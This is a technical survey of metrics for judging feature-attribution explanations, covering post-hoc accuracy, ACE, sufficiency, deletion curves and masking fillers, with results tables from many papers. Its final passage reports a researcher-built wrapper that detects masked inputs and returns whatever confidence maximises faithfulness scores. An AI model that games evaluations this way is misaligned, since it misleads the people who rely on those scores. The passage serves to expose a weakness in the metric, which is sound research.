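The training objective, like comprehensiveness, rewards patches whose removal lowers the probability of the model's label, while ACE rewards patches that keep it high when all the others are removed. Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.95 if it sees patch A or patch B, and 0.5 otherwise. With k = 1, keeping A gives 0.95 and keeping a random patch gives 0.52 on average, so A has an individual effect of 0.43. Removing A changes nothing because B remains, so the objective scores A the same as an empty corner. Now suppose the model needs both patches. Removing A drops the probability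 to 0.5, which the objective rewards, but keeping only A also gives 0.5, so its effect is zero. With k = 2, both the objective and ACE favour A and B together, so the mismatch is worst when k is too small to include all the features that work as a group. Despite this mismatch, Panda and colleagues' selector got the highest ACE in all nine of their comparisons.

### Effects of whole concepts

Patches and words are easy to blank out, but a user may want to know about something larger, such as whether a car in the picture makes a model more likely to report a bicycle. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

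CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

This is the textbook ACE with a concept as the cause. It describes the model's behaviour over many images and not a single decision.

"Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" tested the measure on pictures of a single bar, where the label was the bar's direction and the concept was its colour. The pictures were generated, so a bar could be repainted without changing anything else. In one data set, 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical ones were red. The classifier ignored colour, and the true CaCE was 0.00. Comparing the average outputs for red and green bars gave 0.21, and TCAV, which looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, gave 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the classifier did use colour and the true CaCE was 0.58, but the comparison of averages and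 TCAV both gave 1.00.

The effect is harder to measure for real photographs, because nobody can re-create the scene with only the concept changed. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For the strongly biased bars, generating both images from scratch gave an estimate of 0.59, very close to the truth. Generating a counterpart for each existing image gave only 0.30. The generator can also learn correlations from its training data, and might add a car whenever it generates a bicycle.

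For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), crowdworkers rewrote each of 2,299 restaurant reviews as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and all else the same. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. The effect of one of these concepts on a review is the model's output for the rewritten text minus its output for the original. Both texts are ordinary reviews, unlike an input full of blanks.

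Changing the food described in a text from bad to good raised the star rating predicted by a trained BERT language model by 1.90 stars on average, and raised people's ratings by 1.84. The same change for service raised the model's prediction by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by 0.98. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and both rank the four concepts in the same order. But service affects the model's predictions about 45% more than it affects people's ratings. An explanation of the model should therefore give the effect of service as 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes its effect on diners.

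They then tested how well existing explainers could predict the effect on each review. A simple baseline beat almost all of them. It found a different review with the same food, service, ambiance and noise ratings as the rewritten one, and used the model's output for that review instead.

### From the model back to the world

Panda and colleagues blank out everything except k patches, but several other researchers measure the effect of one feature while keeping every other feature at its actual value. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines such an effect through an imaginary experiment in which the tester controls all the features. The paper uses the effect for one input to explain a prediction and the average effect to explain the model. *A Causality Inspired Framework for Model Interpretation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) finds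 that the scores of some established explainers also correspond to average treatment effects, another name for ACE.

Cheng and colleagues call the average of these one-feature changes the average model intervention effect. They prove that, under four conditions, a feature has a non-zero effect exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome. The conditions are that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data precisely, every conditional independence in the data reflects the causal structure, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and the data include all the relevant variables. The ice cream model breaks the last condition because it leaves out the weather.

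In simulations that met the conditions, the features with non-zero effects agreed almost completely with the true direct causes. Hiding six direct causes that had no stand-in among the remaining features lowered agreement to roughly 70% and accuracy to between 63% and 68%. A user might at least notice from the lower accuracy that something was missing.

However, high accuracy does not guarantee that the features with the largest effects are direct causes of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues trained two models to predict the cost of car insurance claims from simulated data in which the direct causes were damage to the car, its value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate. In the first, a logistic regression, the six largest effects all belonged to damage and theft. In the second, a random forest, the fourth and fifth largest effects belonged to the severity of the accident, which affects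 the cost in the simulation only through other variables.

*FADO* (2026) estimates the effects of real-world interventions directly from a table of data, without a prediction model. It uses a network trained on many artificial data sets with known causes. It ranks features differently from methods that explain predictions, as expected, since a model can predict well from features that don't cause the outcome.

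## Where the two metrics disagree, and why

Suppose two explainers each select features for the same ten inputs to a two-class model. With Explainer A's features, the model gives its original label a probability of 0.51 on every input. With Explainer B's features, that probability is 0.99 on eight inputs and 0.40 on the other two. With random selections of the same size, it averages 0.50.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
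|---|---|---|
| Inputs that keep their label | 10 | 8 |
| Post-hoc accuracy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average probability from the selected features | 0.51 | 0.872 |
| ACE | 0.01 | 0.372 |

A scores higher on post-hoc accuracy, and B scores higher on ACE. A's features are hardly better than random ones, but they always keep the probability just above 0.5, so the label never changes. B finds much more of what the model uses, but it fails to preserve the label on two inputs, which its ACE alone would not show.

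With two classes, a match means that the original label has a probability between 0.5 and 1, and a miss means that it has one between 0 and 0.5. If post-hoc accuracy is a and random features give an average probability r, then

a/2 − r ≤ ACE ≤ (1 + a)/2 − r

provided that ACE uses the model's own label. This range is always 0.5 wide. When r is 0.5, a post-hoc accuracy of 1 is compatible with any ACE from 0 to 0.5, and one of 0.8 with anything from −0.1 to 0.4. The metrics can diverge because post-hoc accuracy ignores how far the probability is from 0.5, and because only ACE depends on r, which varies with the model, the data and k.

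### Four explainers on three tasks

Panda and colleagues calculated both metrics for handwritten 3s and 8s, T-shirts and shoes, and photographs of birds and trucks. Each cell below gives post-hoc accuracy, then ACE. The short, medium and long lists contain four, six and eight patches for the digits and clothing, and 20%, 30% and 40% of the pixels for the photographs. The figures for L2X and the researchers' own selector are averages of five runs.

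| Task | Explainer | Short list | Medium list | Long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Own selector | 0.953 / 0.351 | 0.976 / 0.358 | 0.985 / 0.353 |
| | L2X | 0.942 / 0.318 | 0.970 / 0.341 | 0.981 / 0.343 |
| | Gradient saliency | 0.868 / 0.242 | 0.923 / 0.277 | 0.958 / 0.308 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.804 / 0.127 | 0.832 / 0.142 | 0.844 / 0.151 |
| Clothing | Own selector | 0.910 / 0.177 | 0.956 / 0.193 | 0.978 / 0.163 |
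| | L2X | 0.885 / 0.138 | 0.963 / 0.173 | 0.970 / 0.142 |
| | Gradient saliency | 0.558 / −0.053 | 0.831 / 0.053 | 0.927 / 0.071 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.589 / −0.113 | 0.636 / −0.159 | 0.679 / −0.196 |
| Photographs | Own selector | 0.600 / 0.078 | 0.720 / 0.130 | 0.780 / 0.153 |
| | L2X | 0.510 / −0.017 | 0.600 / 0.080 | 0.660 / 0.101 |
| | Gradient saliency | 0.551 / 0.028 | 0.570 / 0.033 | 0.610 / −0.005 |
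| | Grad-CAM | 0.580 / 0.055 | 0.660 / 0.080 | 0.710 / 0.088 |

On the digits, both metrics rank the explainers in the same order at every list length. On the clothing, Grad-CAM's post-hoc accuracy rises from 0.589 to 0.679 as the list grows, while its ACE falls from −0.113 to −0.196. ACE subtracts the result for random patches, so that result must have improved by 0.083 more than Grad-CAM's. This is probably because Grad-CAM's coarse map gives its highest scores to neighbouring patches, while random patches are scattered and show more of the garment's outline.

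Patches chosen at random supported the network's label better than Grad-CAM's patches did. Without ACE, a reader would probably take the post-hoc accuracy of 0.679 as weak evidence in Grad-CAM's favour, since chance would be about 0.5.

With four patches, Grad-CAM scores higher than gradient saliency on accuracy but lower on ACE. The random reference cannot explain this reversal, because it is the same for both explainers apart from sampling noise. Compared with gradient saliency's patches, Grad-CAM's must therefore leave the network less confident when it still predicts the original label, more confident in the wrong label when it doesn't, or both.

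L2X has the highest accuracy on the clothing data at six patches, 0.963 against 0.956 for the researchers' own selector, but a lower ACE, 0.173 against 0.193. This reversal may be chance, since the standard deviations across runs are 0.006 and 0.014 for accuracy, and 0.018 and 0.016 for ACE.

### What happens as the list grows

Khanal, Brodie and colleagues (2022), in *Causality for Inherently Explainable Transformers*, used the same three tasks and tested selections of up to half of each image. Their model, a vision transformer, processes an image as a sequence of patches. They compared a separate selector, trained with Panda and colleagues' objective, with one built into the classifier. The cells again give post-hoc accuracy and then ACE.

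| Patches kept | Digits, separate | Digits, built-in | Clothing, separate | Clothing, built-in | Photographs, separate | Photographs, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.744 / 0.215 | 0.936 / 0.422 | 0.871 / 0.308 | 0.970 / 0.462 | 0.702 / 0.095 | 0.700 / 0.171 |
| 10% | 0.891 / 0.332 | 0.953 / 0.430 | 0.992 / 0.389 | 0.991 / 0.472 | 0.779 / 0.122 | 0.808 / 0.280 |
| 25% | 0.952 / 0.302 | 0.969 / 0.415 | 0.995 / 0.195 | 0.992 / 0.449 | 0.774 / 0.134 | 0.820 / 0.275 |
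| 50% | 0.969 / 0.196 | 0.968 / 0.318 | 0.986 / 0.033 | 0.987 / 0.316 | 0.778 / 0.130 | 0.832 / 0.269 |

For the separate selector on clothing, going from 10% to 50% of the patches leaves accuracy near 0.99 but cuts ACE from 0.389 to 0.033. Accuracy has almost no room to rise because a tenth of the image is already enough for the label. ACE can fall even if the selector is no worse, because a random half of the image probably shows the garment clearly too. By the inequality above, random patches give an average probability of at most 0.61 at 10%. At 50% they could give as much as 0.96, and then no selector could have an ACE above 0.04.

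The built-in selector still has an ACE of 0.316 at 50%, and Khanal and colleagues conclude that it explains better. But the two selectors explain different models. The built-in version trains the classifier and selector together, with an objective that partly rewards a low probability for the label when the selected patches are removed. The classifier can therefore learn to depend on the patches it selects, and a random half of the image contains only about half of them. Joint training may be useful in a new model, but we can learn little from it about which selector would better explain an existing one. It also lowers accuracy on whole images, from 89.5% for the ordinary transformer to 84.7% at the 50% setting.

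### A causal claim without a causal comparison

Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, also trains a selector to maximise the conditional mutual information between the selected patches and the output, but estimates it with a different measure of entropy. Tan tested the method on 14 pairs of classes at three list lengths, and it had the highest post-hoc accuracy in all 42 comparisons. In the conclusion, Tan credits the method with "superior performance in causal effect and predictive alignment".

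All of Tan's results tables report post-hoc accuracy, and none reports ACE. To measure post-hoc accuracy, one blanks the patches outside the list. The results show that this seldom changes the label, but not whether the listed patches affect the label more than random ones would. One of Tan's tasks is telling T-shirts from ankle boots, the same task on which Panda and colleagues found a negative ACE for Grad-CAM. Tan's post-hoc accuracies for Grad-CAM on this task, 0.593 to 0.681, are almost the same as theirs and don't reveal the problem.

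The lead over the next-best explainer is also small. On 3s and 8s with eight patches, Tan's selector scores 0.984 and INVASE, a selector designed to choose its own list length, scores 0.982. We can't tell from a difference of 0.002 in surviving labels which selector's patches change the probability more. Tan did not remove the selected patches either, although the training objective depends on what happens without them.

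### Related measures

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, from DeYoung and colleagues, both start from the model's confidence in its label on the whole input:

sufficiency = P(y|x) − P(y|x_S)

comprehensiveness = P(y|x) − P(y|x_rest)

where x_rest is the input without the selected features. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good.

Subtracting the explainer's sufficiency from that of random selections cancels P(y|x) and leaves ACE:

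ACE = sufficiency of random selections − sufficiency of the explainer's selections

ACE and sufficiency therefore rank explainers identically if the model, inputs and list length are the same. ACE adds a meaningful zero, which is the score of an explainer that does only as well as random words. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random word rankings, so readers can calculate an ACE, averaged over list lengths, from their results. On film reviews, sufficiency is 0.330 for random words and 0.093 for LIME, an ACE of 0.237. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against source texts, their sufficiency is 0.122, the same as for random words, so their ACE is 0. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, their sufficiency is 0.583 against 0.487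 for random words, an ACE of −0.096.

Post-hoc accuracy is sufficiency measured with predicted labels instead of probabilities. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines sufficiency this way, as the share of predictions that stay the same when only the kept words remain in the input, averaged over different numbers of kept words. It likewise defines comprehensiveness as the share of predictions that change when those words are removed.

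In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two curves that don't depend on a single k. The deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as the tester removes pixels in order of importance, as in the earlier test on hand signs. A small area under this curve is good. The insertion curve tracks the same probability as the tester adds pixels in the same order to a blurred copy of the image, and a large area is good. Each point on the insertion curve is P(y|x_S) for one value of k, which is the first term of ACE. Subtracting the area for a random order would give an ACE averaged over all values of k.

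| Measure | Features the model receives | What the tester records | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc accuracy | the selected ones | top label | label from the whole input |
| ACE | the selected ones | probability | equally large random selection |
| Sufficiency | the selected ones | probability | whole input |
| Insertion | the selected ones, as the list grows | area under the probability curve | none |
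| Comprehensiveness | all except the selected ones | probability | whole input |
| Deletion | all except the selected ones, as the list grows | area under the probability curve | none |

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one. It also reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so the choice of curve can determine which explainer scores higher. The argument for deletion is strongest at the start of the deletion curve, since both curves pass through heavily altered images. Post-hoc accuracy and ACE are usually calculated on images far from the real one; for example, keeping four patches out of 49 leaves 92% of the image blank.

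### Duplicated evidence

The larger division in the table is between tests that keep the selected features and tests that remove them. For example, one model might give "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a ten-word review contains "superb" or "brilliant", and another might do so only if the review contains both "not" and "bad". Otherwise, each would give 0.40. Like the earlier models with patches A and B, the first needs either one of its two features and the second needs both.

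| What the model needs | Two-word list | Probability from the list alone | Probability from the other eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" or "brilliant" | superb, brilliant | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| "superb" or "brilliant" | superb, film | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "not" and "bad" | not, bad | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| "not" and "bad" | bad, film | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A test that keeps features shows whether a list is enough for the label. For a review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant", the first two lists score the same on every such test. Both preserve the label, and both have an individual effect of 0.34, since two random words give 0.61 on average. Removing the listed features shows whether the model can do without them, and only this test reveals that "superb, film" leaves out a word that would have been enough by itself. For the model that needs "not" and "bad", only keeping features distinguishes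 the complete list from the partial one.

Brain scans are a real example, because one scan can show several haemorrhages and any of them may be enough for a positive result. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examined a network trained to detect them. The researchers searched for small regions that preserved the network's output, and for small regions whose removal returned the output to its baseline. In the scans they show, the regions that preserved the output covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. The regions found by removal covered at least part of every haemorrhage, so a doctor would be wrong to take the regions that preserved the output as everything the network had detected.

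Four existing explainers, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, were also tested on 20 positive scans. Many found small regions that preserved the network's output, but none found regions that were necessary for it. All four could therefore look good on a test that keeps the selected features but never removes them.

Post-hoc accuracy would be nearly useless for one scan in the same study. With all the haemorrhages masked, the network's output was about 0.64, the same as for the average image. If the threshold for a positive label is 0.5 and the average image replaces whatever the explainer leaves out, the network still labels the scan positive when the explainer selects nothing.

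*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) argues that checking only the kept part is a weak test that uninformative explanations can pass. Under a stricter definition, features are sufficient only if every possible input that contains them gets the same label. Suppose a spam filter labels an email legitimate unless it contains a suspicious phrase. Any part of a legitimate email is also labeled legitimate, so post-hoc accuracy on such emails is 1 for any list. If the filter is equally confident about every part, ACE is 0, which correctly shows that the list is no better than a random one.

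Scores for individual features do not reliably reveal duplicates either. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) describes a model for which one of the words "nice" and "good" is redundant when the other is present. SHAP-style scores alone do not show whether the model needs both words or only one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests checking directly by running the model on the unselected features. If the prediction is the same, those features contain another sufficient set. In the film-review test by Liang and colleagues, the model gave the same label for 82.13% of reviews after LIME's ten words were removed, so duplicates are probably common there. This check misses alternative sets that share a feature with the original list.

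When a text contains duplicate evidence, it may also be easier to find a good list of words to keep than a good list of words to remove. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, searched directly for the word lists with the best scores. Their best search method beat the runner-up by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. If many different lists are enough for the label, a mediocre search will find one, but far fewer lists remove every copy of the evidence.

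### Keeping and removing in recent work

Researchers now often report both kinds of test. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to check whether explanations are equally good across genders. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models with some attention layers removed, using the top 10% to 50% of words or word pieces. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) adds deletion curves and compares explainers on six language models.

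The two kinds of test often disagree about which explainer is best. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, attention has better sufficiency than gradients on five of the seven text collections, but gradients have better comprehensiveness on all seven. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a larger reversal on the language models Llama and Mistral. Their own explainer ranked first of nine on removal with both models, but seventh on keeping.

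Huang and Chan used "soft" tests, which keep or remove each word at random with a probability that depends on its score. Originally, these tests kept more words for explainers with higher average scores. On film reviews, they kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 21 with gradient saliency, and random scores did better on the test of keeping words, 0.132 against 0.087. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that the expected share of text kept was the same for every explainer, much as ACE compares selections of equal size. After this correction, the explainers beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. For short lists of words, the explainers' ACE on these models would probably be close to zero.

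In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) use insertion to measure how concise an explanation is for models that predict the outcome of a process, such as a hospital case, from its sequence of events. They add events in order of importance until every case in the data that shares those events gets the same prediction. This compares real cases, so it needs no filler. On one hospital data set, they had to add 27% of the events using their own ranking, 25% using SHAP's and 83% using LIME's. A short list can still omit a duplicate cause. In their example of a road accident, the victim has a head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would be fatal, so naming one accounts for the death but leaves out the other.

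With language models, the duplicate information may come from training rather than the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests which sentences of a prompt led a model to write a given sentence. The researchers run the model on the selected sentences alone, then on the prompt without them, and a second model judges whether each new text still supports the original sentence. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every explainer tested, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. A small drop in support after removal therefore does not show that the model ignored those sentences when it had them.

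## What replaces the removed features, and how it changes the score

Most of the model's input in these tests is filler, such as the blanks around ten selected words of a film review. Post-hoc accuracy and ACE therefore measure the model's response to the selected features and the filler together. An ideal filler would remove information without adding any, but all the common ones add some.

### Fillers for images and tables

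Zero is the simplest filler, and in an image it usually means black. Using it assumes that black carries no information, which is false for handwritten digits. These images normally have white strokes on a black background, so a black patch is evidence that there is no stroke there. An 8 has strokes on the left that a 3 lacks, so blacking out the left side of an 8 turns it into something like a 3. Keeping a patch of background has no effect, because the filler would have made it black anyway. If an explainer returns four background patches for a 3, x_S is a completely black image, and the result depends only on which label the model gives that image.

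Photographs have no standard background, and black patches mislead classifiers in a different way. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and ran a convolutional network on the result. When random squares were missing from a photograph of a flatworm, the network labelled it a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resemble. When half of each image was black, the network's labels shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with a quarter missing, most of the labels that changed had little to do with what was still visible.

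Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. It is harder to notice when it favours a plausible label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives the example of a classifier that finds a tumour in a brain scan but labels the scan "healthy" when irrelevant patches are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. Post-hoc accuracy would count this as a miss even if the explainer had selected the right patches.

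The average value is less extreme than black, but using it assumes that typical values are uninformative. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed value such as the average does not necessarily remove information. For example, a grey patch on a road still looks like road. In a table, replacing a value with the average can also produce unrealistic combinations, such as a toddler's height with an average adult's weight.

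Blurring removes fine detail but keeps colours and large shapes. A model that recognises birds by a dark shape against the sky may predict the same label whichever patches the explainer selects, so blurring can make a poor selection look sufficient. Random noise and random colours hide more but add textures that weren't in the image.

The filler also affects explainers that work by removing features. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the convolutional network with eight filler colours. The top features for one colour overlapped with those for another barely more than random lists would.

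Some models need no filler. A vision transformer tags each patch with its position, so the tester can leave patches out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually predicted the same class or a related one. They then removed the features that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. On the convolutional network with black patches, the prediction changed no faster with LIME's explanations than with random ones. On the transformer with patches left out, it changed fastest with the LIME explanations made for that transformer. A tester using black patches could therefore have dismissed useful explanations as no better than random.

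### Fillers for text

Deleting words can create new meanings. If an explainer selects "not" and "good" from "the plot is not original but the acting is good", deleting the rest leaves "not good". A mask token marks where a word was removed, but using one assumes that the model treats it as an unknown word. Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but stops the other words from attending to the removed ones. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method for language models because deletion would shift the positions of the remaining words and require splitting the text into tokens again.

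The tester can also fill each gap with plausible words from a language model and average the tested model's output over them. This assumes that the words are neutral, but the language model may suggest mostly praise for "the film was ...", and it may restore the removed word if the context makes that word easy to predict.

For images, generative models can produce plausible values for the removed features. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use one to change a single feature of a photograph, such as the railway tracks in a picture of a freight car, and check whether the classifier's label changes. This shows how a classifier responds to a realistic change, but it tests one feature at a time and would not show whether a short list of patches is enough to produce the label.

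Hase and colleagues compared five fillers for text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, choosing the same words for every filler, and took higher accuracy as a sign that the input was less unusual to the model.

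Attention masking and mask tokens did best. On the film sentences, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zeros than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with attention masking. Sampling plausible words produces the most natural text, but it was often more than ten points worse than the best filler, probably because a plausible wrong word can be stronger evidence than a gap. If so, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual an input is, since a natural sentence can also mislead the model.

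The best filler for one model may fail on another. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts to large language models with a mask token, on the grounds that this removes the words' meaning without making the input unusual. That claim is more plausible for BERT, which was trained on text containing mask tokens, than for models trained to continue ordinary text.

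### Removing features and retraining

Masked inputs are usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the label, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

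Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), alters the training images as well as the test images. An explainer ranks the pixels of every image. The tester then replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more the new network's accuracy falls, the better the explainer scores.

Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, replacing the useless features quickly lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy fell only after all 12 useless features had been replaced and they began replacing the informative ones.

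They then applied ROAR to 18 explainers on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy heat maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained, but argue that if its accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall. Suppose the tester removes the snow from every training picture of Ribeiro and colleagues' wolves. A new classifier could learn to use muzzles instead, so its accuracy would stay high and ROAR would give a poor score to the correct explanation, which points to the snow. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more pixels until no substitute is left, but even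 then the test would show which features are informative in the data, not which of them the original classifier used.

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on masks that showed which pixels an explainer had picked, but not their values, identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good explainer leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can answer correctly from the hole. ROAR then gives the explainer a worse score for correctly picking out the object. The same leak can also keep ROAR from detecting an explainer that encodes the label.

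Rong and colleagues therefore designed a filler that is hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little random noise. If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing pixels together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with a fixed filler (correlation −0.01), but their correlation was 0.61 with the new filler. With the new filler, rankings were also similar with and without retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. They therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33. They call the method remove and debias (ROAD),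 and it is still in use, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

ROAD does not remove every effect of mask shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing heat maps before the test improved their average ROAD results in most comparisons, although smoothing adds no information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results up to those of Grad-CAM. Smoothing might improve a map by removing noise, but both results could also occur because the tests favour compact holes.

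The ROAD filler is less suitable for post-hoc accuracy and ACE when only a few patches remain. If four of the 49 patches remain, most missing pixels have no real pixels beside them, so the filler would cover most of the picture with smoothly varying colour.

### What the score of a fixed model depends on

Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a fixed model, replacing the features clearly caused the change in output. A model trained on masked inputs might have responded differently, but it would not be the model being tested.

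They still see a problem with unusual inputs, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On inputs unlike that data, the output can depend heavily on the model's prior (its tendencies before it learns the task) and on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

One example is a BERT model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. If the tester replaces a word with a mask token, the masked input is the same for every word, and it never appeared in training. Suppose one copy of the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask token alone 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. A second copy, trained from a different seed, might agree with the first on every real word but give the mask token 0.80, so its comprehensiveness for "superb" would be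 only 0.15.

Hase and colleagues address this by including masked inputs in training. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 percentage points on average over six data sets, but it raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between fillers.

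The choice of replacement also changed which explainer looked better. The sufficiency scores below are for LIME and Anchors on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Anchors searches for a set of words that nearly always gives the same label. The scores are in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Explainer | Ordinary training | Training with masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
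| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |

Scores often got worse after training with masked inputs. Hase and colleagues think this is because word lists that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unlike its training data. A better score on a model trained without masked inputs is therefore no reason to prefer that model.

Unlike ROAR, this approach needs only one training run for all explainers, and it can test a single explanation. The model under test is also the one that people use, which isn't true of a separate evaluator model such as EVAL-X. But this depends on the developer including masked inputs in training from the start. If a model is already in use, training it on masked inputs later would produce a replacement that behaves slightly differently.

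### Adapting an existing model

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, briefly fine-tune a copy of an existing model on randomly masked inputs. When they test an explanation, they remove only a random part of the features being tested, so that the share removed never exceeds the share masked in training. The copy never sees the explainers' masks during training, so it can't learn to infer labels from them.

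The method was tested on explanations that were assumed to be good and then degraded with increasing amounts of random noise, so the correct ranking was known in advance. The table gives the correlation between the correct ranking and each test's ranking, with signs adjusted so that 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards. The photographs are small images in 100 classes, explained with Grad-CAM. The boiler data are sensor readings for detecting faults, explained with integrated gradients.

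| Data and test | No retraining | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, removing the selected features | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Photographs, keeping only the selected features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler data, removing the selected features | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Boiler data, keeping only the selected features | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

On the photographs, removing features from the original model ranked the noisier explanations higher, and retraining made this worse. Keeping only the selected features, as post-hoc accuracy and ACE do, gave the correct ranking without any adaptation. On the boiler data, however, removing features worked almost perfectly and keeping only the selected ones worked poorly. Always choosing one kind of test therefore doesn't avoid the filler problem.

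Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that F-Fidelity shows how the model would behave if it had been trained on masked inputs, while an auditor needs to know how the deployed model behaves. Hase and colleagues make a similar point about fixed models, although F-Fidelity's further training on random masks changes a model less than ROAR's training from scratch does.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* proposes a smaller change called MCal, which leaves the model alone and corrects its output. MCal multiplies the model's raw label scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each score. It learns the matrix and constants from pairs of whole and masked inputs, so that the corrected label for a masked input matches the model's label for the whole input. The researchers tested MCal on medical images, on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and on tables.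 It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining was better on brain scans. Ordinary fillers gave inconsistent results, and a tree-based model's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the tables.

MCal is trained to produce the same matches that post-hoc accuracy counts, so using it in a test of post-hoc accuracy would require care. It should raise the scores of random feature lists as well as good ones, so scores with MCal can't be compared with scores without it.

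### Same predictions, different scores

If masked inputs are easy to recognise, someone can build a model that treats them differently. Hsia and colleagues did this to show that scores can rise without the explanations improving. They wrapped an existing model in a program that passes ordinary texts to the model, but for masked texts returns whatever confidence gives the best score.

On film reviews, with attention weights as the explainer, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions on the test reviews or the explanations of those predictions. For random explanations, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the original model.

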